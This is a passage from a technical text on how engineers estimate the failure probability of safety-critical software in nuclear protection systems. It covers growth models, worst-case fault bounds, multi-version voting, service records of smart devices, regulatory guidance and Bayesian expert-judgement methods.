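Testing the final version of such a program directly would take 1.14 million years, so the growth model cuts the time by about two-thirds. The calculation also assumes that a line through six points holds for another 17 repairs.

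The improvement may also stop. Littlewood shows the failure rate of a system in service levelling off at around one failure in 100 hours, and says that nobody can tell from the data whether it would eventually approach zero. It could instead settle at a level where the new faults that repairs introduce offset the old ones they remove. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence from Adams that some large systems reach this stage.

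Protection software with a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 might reach it before the gains from further debugging become too small. Littlewood thinks the last repair is a more serious problem for growth models in this case. Most models assume that every repair works, or average out the bad ones, but the failures before a repair contain no information about whether it made the program worse. The only way to gain high confidence in the repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, and that run would support the claim without a growth model. The British nuclear industry therefore requires a new demonstration of reliability, from scratch, after every change to a program.

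### A worst-case bound from the number of faults

Growth models extrapolate from observed failures. In the 1990s, in research for British nuclear operators, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield of the London firm Adelard found a way to predict reliability without failure data. Their method, described in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, needs only the number of faults in the program at the start, N, and the time it has run, t.

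Consider one fault that causes failures at a rate λ. If testers repair a fault as soon as it causes a failure, this fault is still in the program after time t only if it has caused none, which has probability e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore:

λ × e^(−λt)

This is small if λ is large, because the testers have almost certainly found the fault, and it is also small if λ is small, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. It is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e × t), with e about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate, so for N faults:

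expected failure rate ≤ N/(e × t)

For a program that started with 10 faults and has run for 100,000 hours, the bound is 10/(2.718 × 100,000) failures per hour. This is about 3.7 failures per 100,000 hours, or one every 27,000 hours.

The bound applies to the average failure rate. In the worst case, each of the ten faults causes failures at a rate of 1 per 100,000 hours and has a 37% chance of remaining. There is a 53% chance that four or more remain, which would make the true rate at least 4 per 100,000 hours, and a 3% chance that seven or more remain. The formula can provide a best estimate for a PSA, but a licensing claim at 99% confidence would need a larger figure.

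Bishop and Bloomfield make several assumptions:

- the mix of inputs stays the same;
- testers notice every failure and repair the fault at once;
- removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures.

They argue that breaking these assumptions often does little harm in the long run. If the software moves between modes of use, the failure rate jumps whenever it enters a new one, but the bound holds again once the program has spent enough time in all of them. If engineers need three failures to identify each fault, the bound is three times higher. If a repair introduces a new fault, the clock for that fault starts at the repair. The bound therefore cannot yet exclude a serious fault introduced by a repair last week, a problem that growth models share.

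Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of records. In an experiment with three versions of one program, with 31 distinct faults between them, most of the intervals between failures were longer than the bound predicted. One was much shorter because of a faulty repair. A telephone exchange was sometimes more than ten times as reliable as the bound predicted, but its reliability dropped after long use, apparently because new sites used the software differently.

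These comparisons show that the bound is usually pessimistic, by up to about a factor of ten. It is most pessimistic when the faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures, as they did in Adams's data. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derive a less pessimistic bound by assuming that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution.

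The bound falls only in inverse proportion to running time, as does a bound from failure-free tests. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, calculate that reaching the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes up to 10⁹ × N/e hours, where N is the number of faults. That is about 42,000 years for one fault and 420,000 years for ten.

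The formula also requires an estimate of N. Analysts can base it on the program's length or on how much of the code the tests have exercised, but Bishop and Bloomfield concede that it is hard to be sure the estimate is close. The largest gains come when N is probably zero. If an assessor could justify a 90% chance that the software has no dangerous fault, the software would have at least a 90% chance of never failing dangerously, however long it ran. But Bishop and Bloomfield say that convincing arguments for such figures are difficult to construct.

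### Separately written programs

Designers can also have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on each output. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs. The system fails if at least two of them fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, the chance of this is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 in a trillion, per run. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. An engineer could then reach this figure by testing each version only to 1 in a million per run, which takes far less time than testing the whole system to 3 in a trillion.

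The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the system's failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 100 per hour, a million times the calculated rate.

Testers can check independence only by looking for inputs on which two versions fail together, and in a very reliable system those are too rare to observe. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. Suppose the actual rate is once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would then have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

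Butler and Finelli also reject more elaborate models, which estimate how often versions fail together from quantities that are easier to measure. Checking such a model against very reliable systems would take the same impossible amount of testing. Experiments can refute the assumption that versions fail independently for ordinary programs, but they cannot confirm it for very reliable ones.

In the best-known experiment on whether versions of a program fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together so much more often than independence predicts that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at 99% confidence.

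Versions written by different teams fail together partly because the teams make similar mistakes. Littlewood adds that some inputs are harder to handle than others, which makes versions fail together even if the teams have nothing in common. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and two programs each fail on one hard demand in ten, independently, and never on the rest. Each program then has a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Both fail on 1 in 100 of the hard demands, or 1 in 10,000 of all demands, which is a hundred times the 1 in a million obtained by multiplying their pfds.

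Voting still helps in this example, since the pair is one-tenth as likely to fail as either program alone. Littlewood says experiments consistently show some improvement from voting, but it is difficult to know how much in a particular case. The same difficulty arises when a safety case multiplies the pfds of a primary and a secondary protection system. If each has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, the product is 1 in a million, and confirming that figure at 99% confidence would take 4.6 million tests of the two systems together.

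### Where testing is long enough

The infeasibility argument has had two kinds of opponent. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini describe practitioners who reject any failure probability for design faults because they think asking suppliers for one wastes money and encourages self-deception. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ per hour and conclude that aviation was right to certify software on good practice alone.

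Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. Each group believes that some practices give better assurance than others, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to tell which ones do without asking how often the resulting systems would fail. They think it is useful to know if confidence is low before a system enters service.

They also point out that their earlier article sets no fixed limit, although many later authors cite it for one, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The lowest failure rate that anyone can support depends on the system, the money available for tests and what engineers know about similar systems. They call it absurd to apply the same limit to a protection system with a few lines of code and to a national air traffic control network.

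In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, who worked at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues that modest reliability figures are both useful and practical to obtain. He considers a system that fails if part C fails, or if some software and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and the backup has one of 10⁻². Analysts sometimes give software an implausibly low figure, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the weakest point. If the evidence for the software supports only 10⁻², the software and backup together have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of C, and engineers who concentrated on C would have worked on the wrong part. An estimate of the software's failure probability within a factor of ten would be enough to avoid this mistake.

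Ashmore's test equipment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. Claiming a failure rate of 1 in a million with 99% confidence takes 4.6 million tests, which a 32-core computer could run in less than eight minutes at that speed. The same number of ten-minute reactor simulations would take 88 years.

Some software has so few possible inputs that testers can try them all. Ashmore's example is a program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three on-off signals, which have about 134 million combinations. The 32-core computer could run all of them in under four hours. The result needs no confidence level or operational profile, but it does depend on the oracle judging each output correctly. A fourth 8-bit number would extend the run to 39 days, and a fifth to 27 years. A protection system that stores several readings to detect a rapid change soon has far too many combinations to test.

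Ashmore accepts that these methods do not suit every program. For software that runs continuously, 4.6 million tests become 4.6 million hours, which he calls "stretching the bounds of plausibility". He also leaves out errors in the requirements and assumes that the test equipment behaves like the real hardware.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because they consider different kinds of program. Ashmore's examples finish a test in milliseconds or have few possible inputs, while Butler and Finelli consider programs that run continuously in real time. A reactor protection system falls between these two kinds of program.

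### Very reliable systems that nobody could certify as such

The infeasibility argument is about what engineers can show before a system enters service, and a system may well be much better than they can show. Engineers can hardly use a 1,000-hour test to distinguish a program with no faults from one that fails once in a million hours, a thousand times more often than the aviation target allows. The first would certainly pass, and the second would pass with a probability of 99.9%.

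There is evidence of very low failure rates for some systems, but it became available only after they had been in use for a very long time. In their 2000 paper, Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for potentially safety-related functions in some control and monitoring systems. They also cite a tentative analysis of American aviation records that puts certain aircraft software between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. One type of telephone switch had less than two hours of downtime from all causes in 40 years.

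These examples probably make software in general look more reliable than it is, because most of the good records come from industries that demand very high reliability. Littlewood notes that recent airliners have been as safe as engineers claimed they would be, but equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996. A good record can also end suddenly. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

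Replacing the software with hard-wired equipment does not remove the problem if the equipment must do the same complicated job, because complex hardware also contains design faults. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing plants so that the software does not need a very low failure rate, for example by adding a separate protection system.

A large fleet of aircraft can eventually accumulate enough hours to show how reliable its software was. Reactor protection software will not accumulate enough demands to do the same. If 100 stations ran identical software for 60 years, with one demand a year each and no failures, that record would support a pfd of only about 1 in 1,300 at 99% confidence.

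## Does a good service record show that an off-the-shelf device is reliable?

Reactor protection software accumulates demands slowly because few stations run it, but mass-produced instruments accumulate operating experience quickly. If a manufacturer has 10,000 pressure transmitters in refineries, chemical works and power stations, they run for a combined 87.6 million hours a year. Many of these instruments are now smart devices, meaning that they contain embedded software and were not developed for nuclear use. If no customer has complained about the software in all that time, an operator may doubt that a few thousand tests would add much evidence.

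### Why stations buy devices they cannot inspect

Operators often have little choice but to use smart devices, because the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software notes that these are replacing conventional sensors and actuators, which are becoming unavailable. According to Guerra and Sheridan (2014), in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, smart devices also measure more accurately, filter out noise better and make calibration and fault diagnosis easier. An operator may buy one by accident, because a manufacturer can put a microprocessor into a familiar product without customers noticing. The Task Force therefore expects operators' purchasing arrangements to catch such changes.

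The software can be much larger than the device's job suggests. One smart sensor that the nuclear industry analysed had 16,000 lines of code for its own functions and another 100,000 for Fieldbus, a digital network that connects industrial instruments. The communications code was as long as the program in Sizewell B's primary protection system. A station may install the same model in several channels or systems, so one fault could disable them all.

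An assessor would like to read the code and the records of how its developers wrote and tested it, but manufacturers seldom allow this. A review takes up their engineers' time and may expose their intellectual property or reveal anomalies in their products. The nuclear industry buys too few devices to put much pressure on manufacturers. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK*, explains that the British regulator still expects operators to obtain this evidence, often by signing non-disclosure agreements. Sometimes nobody can supply it. Guerra and Sheridan have assessed older instruments whose manufacturers had archived or lost the documents, or whose developers had left.

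### What failure-free hours are worth

For a device that works continuously, the usual calculation uses failure-free hours instead of demands. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the results, and the last column below shows how long 1,000 devices would take to accumulate those hours.

| Claimed failure rate | Hours at 95% | Hours at 99% | Time for 1,000 devices (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 | 19 days |
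| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million | 6 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 5 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 460 million | 53 years |

Relying on a service record therefore looks cheaper and faster than testing. Kuball puts the cost of EDF Energy's tests on its motor protection relays at £50,000 to £70,000, and the work took about two years, partly because of Covid restrictions.

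IEC 61508 has an annex that applies this calculation to existing software, whose developers may not have followed the standard's methods. Ladkin and Littlewood found the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors had told Ladkin that a sizeable number of developers wanted to put their operating hours into the formula to get a safety integrity level (SIL). Ladkin and Littlewood think this generally fails because the conditions behind the formula do not hold.

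In one example, a client wants to run a SIL 3 function on a real-time operating system and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. SIL 3 requires a failure rate below 1 in 10 million hours, so 46 million failure-free hours would be enough at 99% confidence. But an operating system's hours are not independent trials, and Ladkin considers such a demonstration nearly infeasible. The annex nevertheless recommends its approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems.

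A service record is much better evidence of reliability for a simple transmitter that repeats the same short calculation. Even then, the operator has to work out which of the operating hours reported by the manufacturer apply to the device it is buying.

### Which hours count

Suppose a manufacturer reports 50 million hours without a software failure. The version now on sale accounts for 20 million of those hours, and for 5 million of the 20 million, customers used settings and had a purpose similar to those of the intended use. Customers also report only one failure in ten. The table shows how much of the claim remains after accounting for each of these facts.

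| Evidence that remains | Equivalent hours | Supported failure rate (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 50 million | 1 in 10.9 million hours |
| Same software version | 20 million | 1 in 4.3 million hours |
| Same settings and similar use | 5 million | 1 in 1.1 million hours |
| Allowing for unreported failures | 500,000 | 1 in 109,000 hours |

The record seemed to show a failure rate in the SIL 3 range, but what is left supports only SIL 1.

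A device's version number does not always reliably identify its software. The Task Force requires operators to take practicable steps to ensure that a changed program does not arrive under an old version number. Operating hours from another version can count if an analysis shows that the changes did not affect the parts the operator relies on. After the device passes its assessment, the operator must also check that each unit on site contains the assessed version.

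EDF Energy's strain detector missed alarms because it rounded a seven-second setting down to five. A customer who set it to five or ten seconds would never have seen the fault, so a thousand such customers could have run the detector for decades and truthfully reported no failures.

The use has to be similar too, since a change in the mix of demands changes the failure rate. Kuball gives the example of variable speed drives for gas circulator motors, which EDF Energy uses differently from the drives' usual customers. Those customers' operating hours, however many, provide little evidence of how reliably the drives handle starts and restarts that only EDF's plant requires.

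### Failures that nobody reports

Unreported failures weaken a service record in the same way that an oracle's oversights weaken a test. If a fraction r of failures reaches the manufacturer, a silent record of T hours supports a failure rate of:

4.6 ÷ (r × T) at 99% confidence

If r is one-tenth, 4.6 million hours of operation support a claim of one failure per 100,000 hours instead of one per million hours. Supporting a claim of one per million hours would take 46 million hours of operation.

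Failures go unreported for ordinary reasons. A technician restarts a frozen transmitter, it works again, and the technician doesn't report the failure. Someone throws away a cheap device that is out of warranty. The Task Force adds that good records cost money and require confidentiality agreements. It also notes that operators may not have to tell the regulator about events unrelated to safety, although the same failure could be dangerous in another application. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that one failure can also hide another. If a power supply fails at the same time as the software, the report will probably mention only the power supply.

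The operator needs a second source to estimate r, the fraction of failures that get into the manufacturer's record. If a station that checks its own transmitters carefully finds 20 failures in a few years, and two of them are in the manufacturer's database, the best estimate of r is one-tenth. But the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so the true failure rate could be about 100 times the rate in the record.

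This estimate is probably too favourable for software, because customers are more likely to return a dead circuit board than a device that recovered after a restart. A transmitter that occasionally gives a plausible but wrong reading may never produce a report. For a fault of this kind r is zero, and no number of hours is enough. The Task Force requires evidence that the data collection has not missed any safety-significant faults. A manufacturer that relies on customer complaints will find this evidence very hard to provide.

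### Hours spent waiting

Many devices in safety systems have to act only occasionally. A motor protection relay disconnects the motor when the current is too high and otherwise only monitors it. Suppose 10,000 relays run for a year, and each motor draws an excessive current once in 50 years. The 87.6 million hours of service then include about 200 demands. If no failures are reported, and customers report every failure, the record supports a pfd of 1 in 44 at 99% confidence. If customers report only one failure in ten, the same record supports about 1 in 4.

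If each relay faces one demand in 50 years, it would take about 23,000 relay-years of service to collect the 459 failure-free demands behind EDF Energy's target for its relays. Kuball estimates that EDF needed three to six months to specify the tests and another six months to run and analyse them. The relays had since worked on site for more than two years without problems, but this adds almost nothing to the numerical claim unless the motors developed faults during that time.

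Records of successful demands are rare. The Task Force observes that stations have traditionally recorded their instruments' behaviour only when something went wrong, so nobody knows how often the instruments worked when needed. It recommends recording the types and number of demands as well as the running time. Earlier tests can also omit the function a station needs. Others had tested EDF's strain detector extensively, but not the rate-of-change alarm that EDF needed.

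### How a British operator justifies a smart device

ONR applies the same principles to smart devices as to other computer-based systems, with some allowance for the manufacturer's confidential information and the devices' simpler functions. Without a robust justification, an operator can claim a pfd no better than about 3 in 10. To claim a lower pfd, the operator needs both production excellence, meaning evidence that the manufacturer specified, built and tested the device well, and independent confidence building, meaning checks by people independent of the manufacturer.

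The operator first decides what the device has to do and how important this is to safety, from class 3 up to class 1. The assessors then compare the manufacturer's development process with IEC 61508, because few manufacturers follow nuclear standards. In Britain they usually do this with EMPHASIS, a questionnaire based on that standard and developed by a forum of British nuclear organisations. EMPHASIS dates from 2005, according to the trade article *Moore Industries places emphasis on nuclear safety critical applications*.

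An EMPHASIS assessment covers the manufacturer's procedures and the evidence for the particular product. *PR 9116-EMP and PR 9113-EMP now EMPHASIS assessed* reports on two devices that had completed this assessment. AWE, which makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, had identified them as possible replacements for obsolete safety equipment.

Most assessments of commercial products will probably find gaps, and the operator has to deal with each one. ONR accepts that other evidence can make up for a minor gap. If a manufacturer has no formal training programme, for instance, the assessors might review its engineers' qualifications instead. For a more serious gap, the manufacturer may have to improve its design documents, or the operator may have to run extra tests.

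The assessors choose the independent checks once they know how the device works. ONR gives the following example of a graded approach, which it does not regard as definitive.

| Safety class | Development evidence | Suitable independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | SIL 1 | Type tests, commissioning tests, maintenance records, data on prior use, the manufacturer's reputation, analysis of hardware failures |
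| 2 | SIL 2 | All of the above, plus analysis of the source code and certification backed by evidence |
| 1 | SIL 3 | All of the above, plus statistical testing, an independent functional safety assessment and a review of the software tools |

A service record ("data on prior use") appears in every class, but always as one item among several. ONR also wants the data to come from reputable sources.

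Operators often have difficulty getting a device's source code. ONR may accept a class 3 device without it if the operator does more testing. For class 2, ONR expects the operator to make every reasonable attempt to get the code before relying on statistical testing instead. An operator may assess a device once for use in many places, but still has to show that it suits each of them.

Kuball says that EDF Energy uses specialist testing mainly when it needs high reliability or when the development evidence has significant gaps. The company tested its steam relief valve controller statistically because it could make only a restricted assessment of how the manufacturer had developed the device.

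For the speed drives, EDF chose what Kuball calls enhanced functional testing. The EMPHASIS assessment had left significant gaps, and the manufacturer had not followed IEC 61508. The testers varied the way the motors started and ran up to speed, and restarted the drives after the motors had coasted down to different speeds. They did not try to match how often each situation occurs on the plant, so the tests cannot support a pfd claim. The tests did show that the drives could handle situations that their usual customers might never create, and the testers also checked the software that engineers use to configure the drives.

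A test campaign avoids most of the weaknesses of a service record. The testers know the version and settings, they choose the demands, and an oracle checks every response, whereas a service record relies on customers to report failures. However, a laboratory cannot easily reproduce years of heat, vibration and electrical noise. A service record is better evidence of how the device withstands these conditions, provided that someone would have noticed the failures they caused.

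### When the development records are missing

Guerra and Sheridan distinguish between two kinds of old instrument that look alike at first. Tests, code analysis and field records can make up for some of the missing evidence when the manufacturer worked carefully but has lost the documents. Tests and field records are much less useful if the manufacturer never had a disciplined process and did not track versions, because nobody can say which version of the software they concern.

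They also describe a method for components that nobody can justify directly, such as an ordinary PC running Windows. The analyst assumes that the PC may fail, works out what each failure would cause, and adds safeguards where the consequences are unacceptable. British operators typically use this method only where the required pfd is no better than 1 in 10. The method does not use the millions of hours that such PCs have run elsewhere. That seems sensible for a component this complex, because a station's PC will run a different mix of programs and updates from nearly all the others.

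### The regulators' common position

In its 2026 revision of the chapters on existing software and operating experience, the Task Force holds that operating experience alone cannot justify a safety system, or even a less important safety-related one. Operating hours can count only in the way that factory or site tests would, and they are not evidence that the design is good or that the device does the right job. To claim any credit for them, the operator has to show that the functions in use and the range and rate of the inputs are the same as in the recorded installations.

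The Task Force's position is stricter than ONR's guidance in one respect. It generally gives no credit for experience from applications unrelated to safety unless very stringent conditions are met, which would rule out most of a typical manufacturer's record. ONR, a member of the Task Force, asks only for reputable sources. ONR reissued its guide in December 2023 without technical changes, and the next major review is due in December 2026.

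For safety systems, the Task Force links access to the source code to the reliability claim. Where the required pfd is worse than 1 in 100, the operator may not need the code. At 1 in 1,000, the operator has to analyse both the code and the circuits. For a claim of 1 in 100, the Task Force lists three options in order of preference:

- obtain the code and analyse it;
- show that attempts to obtain it failed and that no conventional or already justified device is available, then test the device statistically;
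- use different instruments for the same job, each with a weaker claim, and show that they are unlikely to fail together.

None of these options lets a service record replace the code on its own.

The US NRC is not a member of the Task Force, though its staff attend meetings and comment on drafts. It has published the 2022 edition as a technical reference but does not endorse it for regulatory use.

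### Certificates and pooled records

Manufacturers often argue that a certificate from an independent body should be enough. The Task Force replies that a certificate is not specific to the station or the device's job there, so it can contribute to a safety case but cannot replace one. Parkes says certificates may support the case for less critical devices if the operator examines the evidence behind them and any limits on use.

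Pooling the records of many certified products gives a larger total of operating hours. Suppose 50 certified products have run for a combined billion hours and nobody has reported a software failure. If customers report every failure, the average failure rate across those hours is below 1 in 217 million hours at 99% confidence. But if the product a station wants to buy contributed only a million of those hours, its own record supports only a limit of 1 in 217,000 hours. The other 49 products are relevant only if certification makes products alike in reliability. The pooled record is some evidence for that, and an assessor could reasonably start with a more favourable prior for a certified product. It would be much weaker evidence if the certified products were mostly simple and the station's device was not.

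## How can expert judgement be turned into a number?

Any Bayesian estimate needs a prior, and where tests and service records are scarce, the prior can decide the result. The prior usually comes from people who know how a program was specified, written and checked. Few of them think in failure probabilities, which a PSA requires. An experienced reviewer may instead say that the requirements were thorough and the testing a little thin.

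### How a Bayesian network works

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. Each quantity has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the quantities with arrows pointing to it. When someone observes one quantity, they can use the rules of probability to update the probabilities of the others.

The NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2018) shows how evidence changes probabilities with the example of a Mr Holmes, who finds his lawn wet one morning. The cause could be rain, to which he had given a 20% chance, or a sprinkler he forgot to turn off, to which he had given 10%. At least one of these would happen on 28% of mornings, so the wet lawn raises the probability of rain to 0.2/0.28, or 71%, and that of the sprinkler to 36%. Holmes then sees that the lawn of his neighbour, Dr Watson, is wet too.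 Watson has no sprinkler, so rain is now certain. The probability that Holmes left his sprinkler on falls back to 10%, because rain already explains both wet lawns.

In a Bayesian network for software, the hidden cause is the quality of the development work, and its effects are the plans, reviews and test records that an assessor can examine.

### Counting faults through five phases

Brookhaven National Laboratory and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute built the NRC's network to estimate how many faults remain in a finished protection program, and from that its pfd. They divided development into requirements, design, coding, testing and installation phases. Each phase has two hidden quantities, the quality of the development work and the quality of the independent checking, each of which can be high, medium or low.

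An expert scores a list of activities in each phase, such as the hazard analysis or the plan for acceptance tests. Medium means that the team did everything the standards require, high means that it did significantly more, and low means that some of the required work was unsatisfactory. The scores revise the probabilities of high, medium and low quality, and these determine the fault count:

faults left after a phase = faults left from earlier phases + new faults − faults found by the checkers

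The number of new faults depends on the quality of development and the size of the program. The researchers measured size in function points, which count a program's inputs, outputs and stored data instead of its lines of code. The chance that the checkers find a fault depends on the quality of checking, the size of the program, and whether the fault is new or left over from an earlier phase.

The arrows run from quality to the scores, so the table for each score needs only three columns, one for each level of quality. If they ran the other way, the table for development quality in the requirements phase would need a column for every combination of its twelve scores, or 531,441 columns. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) had already found, in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, that obtaining even one large table from experts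 raised difficult questions about how to fill in such tables.

This arrangement assumes that the scores in a phase are independent once the quality is known. Some of the experts the researchers consulted disagreed because, for example, a poor analysis of which components are critical can spoil other work that relies on it. The researchers ignored such links for simplicity, so the network treats related shortcomings as separate evidence and probably produces overconfident results. When an expert scored nine of one system's design checks low and seven medium, the network gave a 99% probability that design checking was of low quality.

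### Where the probabilities came from

The researchers questioned experts in three rounds, a procedure called expert elicitation. Thirteen software specialists reviewed the structure of the network. Some wanted a score for staff competence, but the researchers thought the other scores already reflected it. Seven experts from different organisations in the nuclear industry then supplied the probabilities, though only two completed the whole questionnaire.

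In the third round, one person scored the activities for each of two trial systems. A user of the system scored the first, the loop control system of the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, which had no counted failures in 10,000 statistical tests. One of its developers scored the second, a Korean prototype of a reactor protection system. That developer had also taken part in the first two rounds.

Because the experts supplied so little, the researchers combined the experts' estimates with published data on software projects in general and with the fault records of the two small trial systems. Adding the fault records halved the estimate for medium-quality work, from 5.8 new faults per function point over the five phases to 2.9.

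The quality of the development work has much less effect. In the final version, high-quality work introduces 2.2 faults per function point and low-quality work 3.2.

### From faults to a pfd

The researchers also used service records to estimate how much each remaining fault adds to the pfd. They found about 4,460 demands on five families of digital protection equipment, with no failures. They knew of one failure in other equipment, which connects loads to an emergency diesel generator at the Turkey Point station in Florida. They left out this failure, which occurred during a test in 1994, because nobody had counted the demands on such equipment.

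They estimated an average pfd of 5.5 in 10,000 for software of this kind from the 4,460 demands. This is about two and a half times what a uniform prior would give if all the demands had fallen on one system, because the estimate allows for differences between the families. They assumed that a typical program has 50 function points and medium scores throughout. The network gives such a program an average of 6.4 remaining faults, so each fault adds about 1 in 10,000 to the pfd.

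| | Typical program | Idaho control system | Korean prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in function points | 50 | 41 | 56 |
| Activities scored low | none | 48 of 125 | 57 of 113 |
| Average number of faults left | 6.4 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Average pfd | 5.5 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 | 9.5 in 10,000 |
| Median pfd | 29 in a million | 9 in a million | 19 in a million |

The average for each trial system is at least 50 times the median, because a small chance that the software is very bad accounts for most of the average. A PSA needs the average, which is the probability of failure on the next demand, but it depends on the extreme end of a distribution whose shape the researchers had to assume.

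The pfds depend mostly on the service records. The network contributes only the ratio of a system's fault count to that of the typical program. If the experts had doubled all their estimates of new faults, both counts would have doubled and the pfds would have stayed about the same. The quality scores do not change the ratio much either. The Korean prototype scored low on half its activities, yet it averages only about 40% more remaining faults per function point than a program with medium scores throughout.

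The estimate of size matters more. The researchers had to convert the Korean prototype's code into function points, and the result ranged from 42 to 120 depending on the conversion factor. Across that range, the average number of remaining faults goes from 7 to 30, and the pfd from about 7.5 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000.

The researchers consulted two specialists in Bayesian networks, one of whom questioned the step from the number of faults to a pfd because it treats all faults as equally likely to cause a failure. Adams's data from IBM support the objection, because some faults caused failures thousands of times more often than others. Two programs with six faults left in each can therefore have very different pfds. The researchers replied that an average is the practical choice when nobody knows what the remaining faults are.

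The NRC says that using these results in regulatory decisions is "inappropriate" because the data were limited and the researchers had incomplete knowledge of the two systems. The study shows that a network can produce a pfd, but its figures for both systems are essentially the service-record average, modestly adjusted.

### What 99% confidence is worth

The NRC's questionnaire asked each expert for more than a thousand probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two, and assumes the worst about everything else. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) to check a kind of argument they had encountered in the discussions about Sizewell B. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that people were fairly confident the primary protection system's pfd was better than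 1 in 10,000, so it was cautious enough to treat 1 in 1,000 as the true value. By this account, the 5,000 simulated demands came only after the station had its licence.

Suppose an expert is 1 − x sure that the pfd is below y, and will say nothing more. The worst case consistent with this statement places all of the expert's confidence on a pfd of exactly y, and all of the doubt on a system that fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then:

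y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

Bishop and colleagues give the example of someone who is 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 100,000 and concludes that it is certainly below 1 in 1,000. With x = 0.01 and y = 0.00001, the formula gives about 1 in 100, so the supposedly cautious figure of 1 in 1,000 could be ten times too low.

The result can never be smaller than the doubt, x. To claim 1 in 1,000 from a belief in 1 in 10,000, the expert has to be 99.91% sure of that belief. Even with a belief in 1 in a million, the expert must still be 99.90% sure. Bishop and colleagues concede that a bound from prior belief alone is too pessimistic for practical use.

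The formula does show how much depends on the assessor's confidence, which standards seldom mention. IEC 61508 gives no guidance on how confident an assessor should be that a system meets its SIL. If an assessor is 95% sure that a system meets SIL 3 and can say nothing else, the worst-case failure probability is about 1 in 20, which is in the SIL 1 band. In the 1990s, members of the official study group that Littlewood chaired suggested requiring British operators to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in their safety claims, but the idea had not been adopted by 2011.

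An analyst can put a worst-case figure straight into a PSA and get a cautious accident frequency. But multiplying the figures for two protection systems is not safe if the same doubt applies to both. If there is a 10% chance that a shared mistake makes both systems useless, each has a worst-case pfd of about 1 in 10. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100, but the chance that both systems fail is about 1 in 10.

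### Adding failure-free tests

The bound is so high because it allows for a system that always fails, which a single successful test rules out. Bishop and colleagues prove that after n failure-free tests the worst case still has only two possible pfds. One is y and, if the expert's doubt is small, the other is close to 1/n. The reason is the same as for Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case fault, which causes one failure, on average, in the time a program has run.

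In one example, an expert is 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 2,000. The worst-case figure is 1 in 95 before any tests and 1 in 1,745 after 50 failure-free tests. Fifty tests alone would support only a very weak claim, but the expert already thought a bad system unlikely, and the tests largely rule out the worst possibilities.

Further tests soon stop helping, because the figure cannot fall below 1 in 2,000. The worst case places none of the expert's belief on lower values, so even a million successful tests could not bring the figure below that limit. Few experts would accept this as a description of their own beliefs. To claim a lower figure, the expert has to say something about how likely a very small pfd is, and Bishop and colleagues note that people estimate extreme probabilities badly.

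### Believing that there are no faults

The expert can avoid this difficulty by giving a probability, θ, that the software has no faults at all, in which case its pfd is zero. If the expert says nothing about the remaining 1 − θ, the worst case puts all of it on a single pfd, z. After n failure-free tests, the expected pfd is:

(1 − θ) × z × (1 − z)^n ÷ [θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − z)^n]

The bound is the largest value of this expression for any z. For a belief of 90% and 4,600 tests, the worst z is about 1 in 4,400, which gives a bound of 1 in 117,000. The table gives the bound for other beliefs, with the uniform prior for comparison.

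| Prior | After 4,600 failure-free tests | After 46,000 failure-free tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 4,602 | 1 in 46,002 |
| 10% sure of no faults | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 50% sure | 1 in 16,500 | 1 in 165,000 |
| 90% sure | 1 in 117,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 99% sure | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 12 million |

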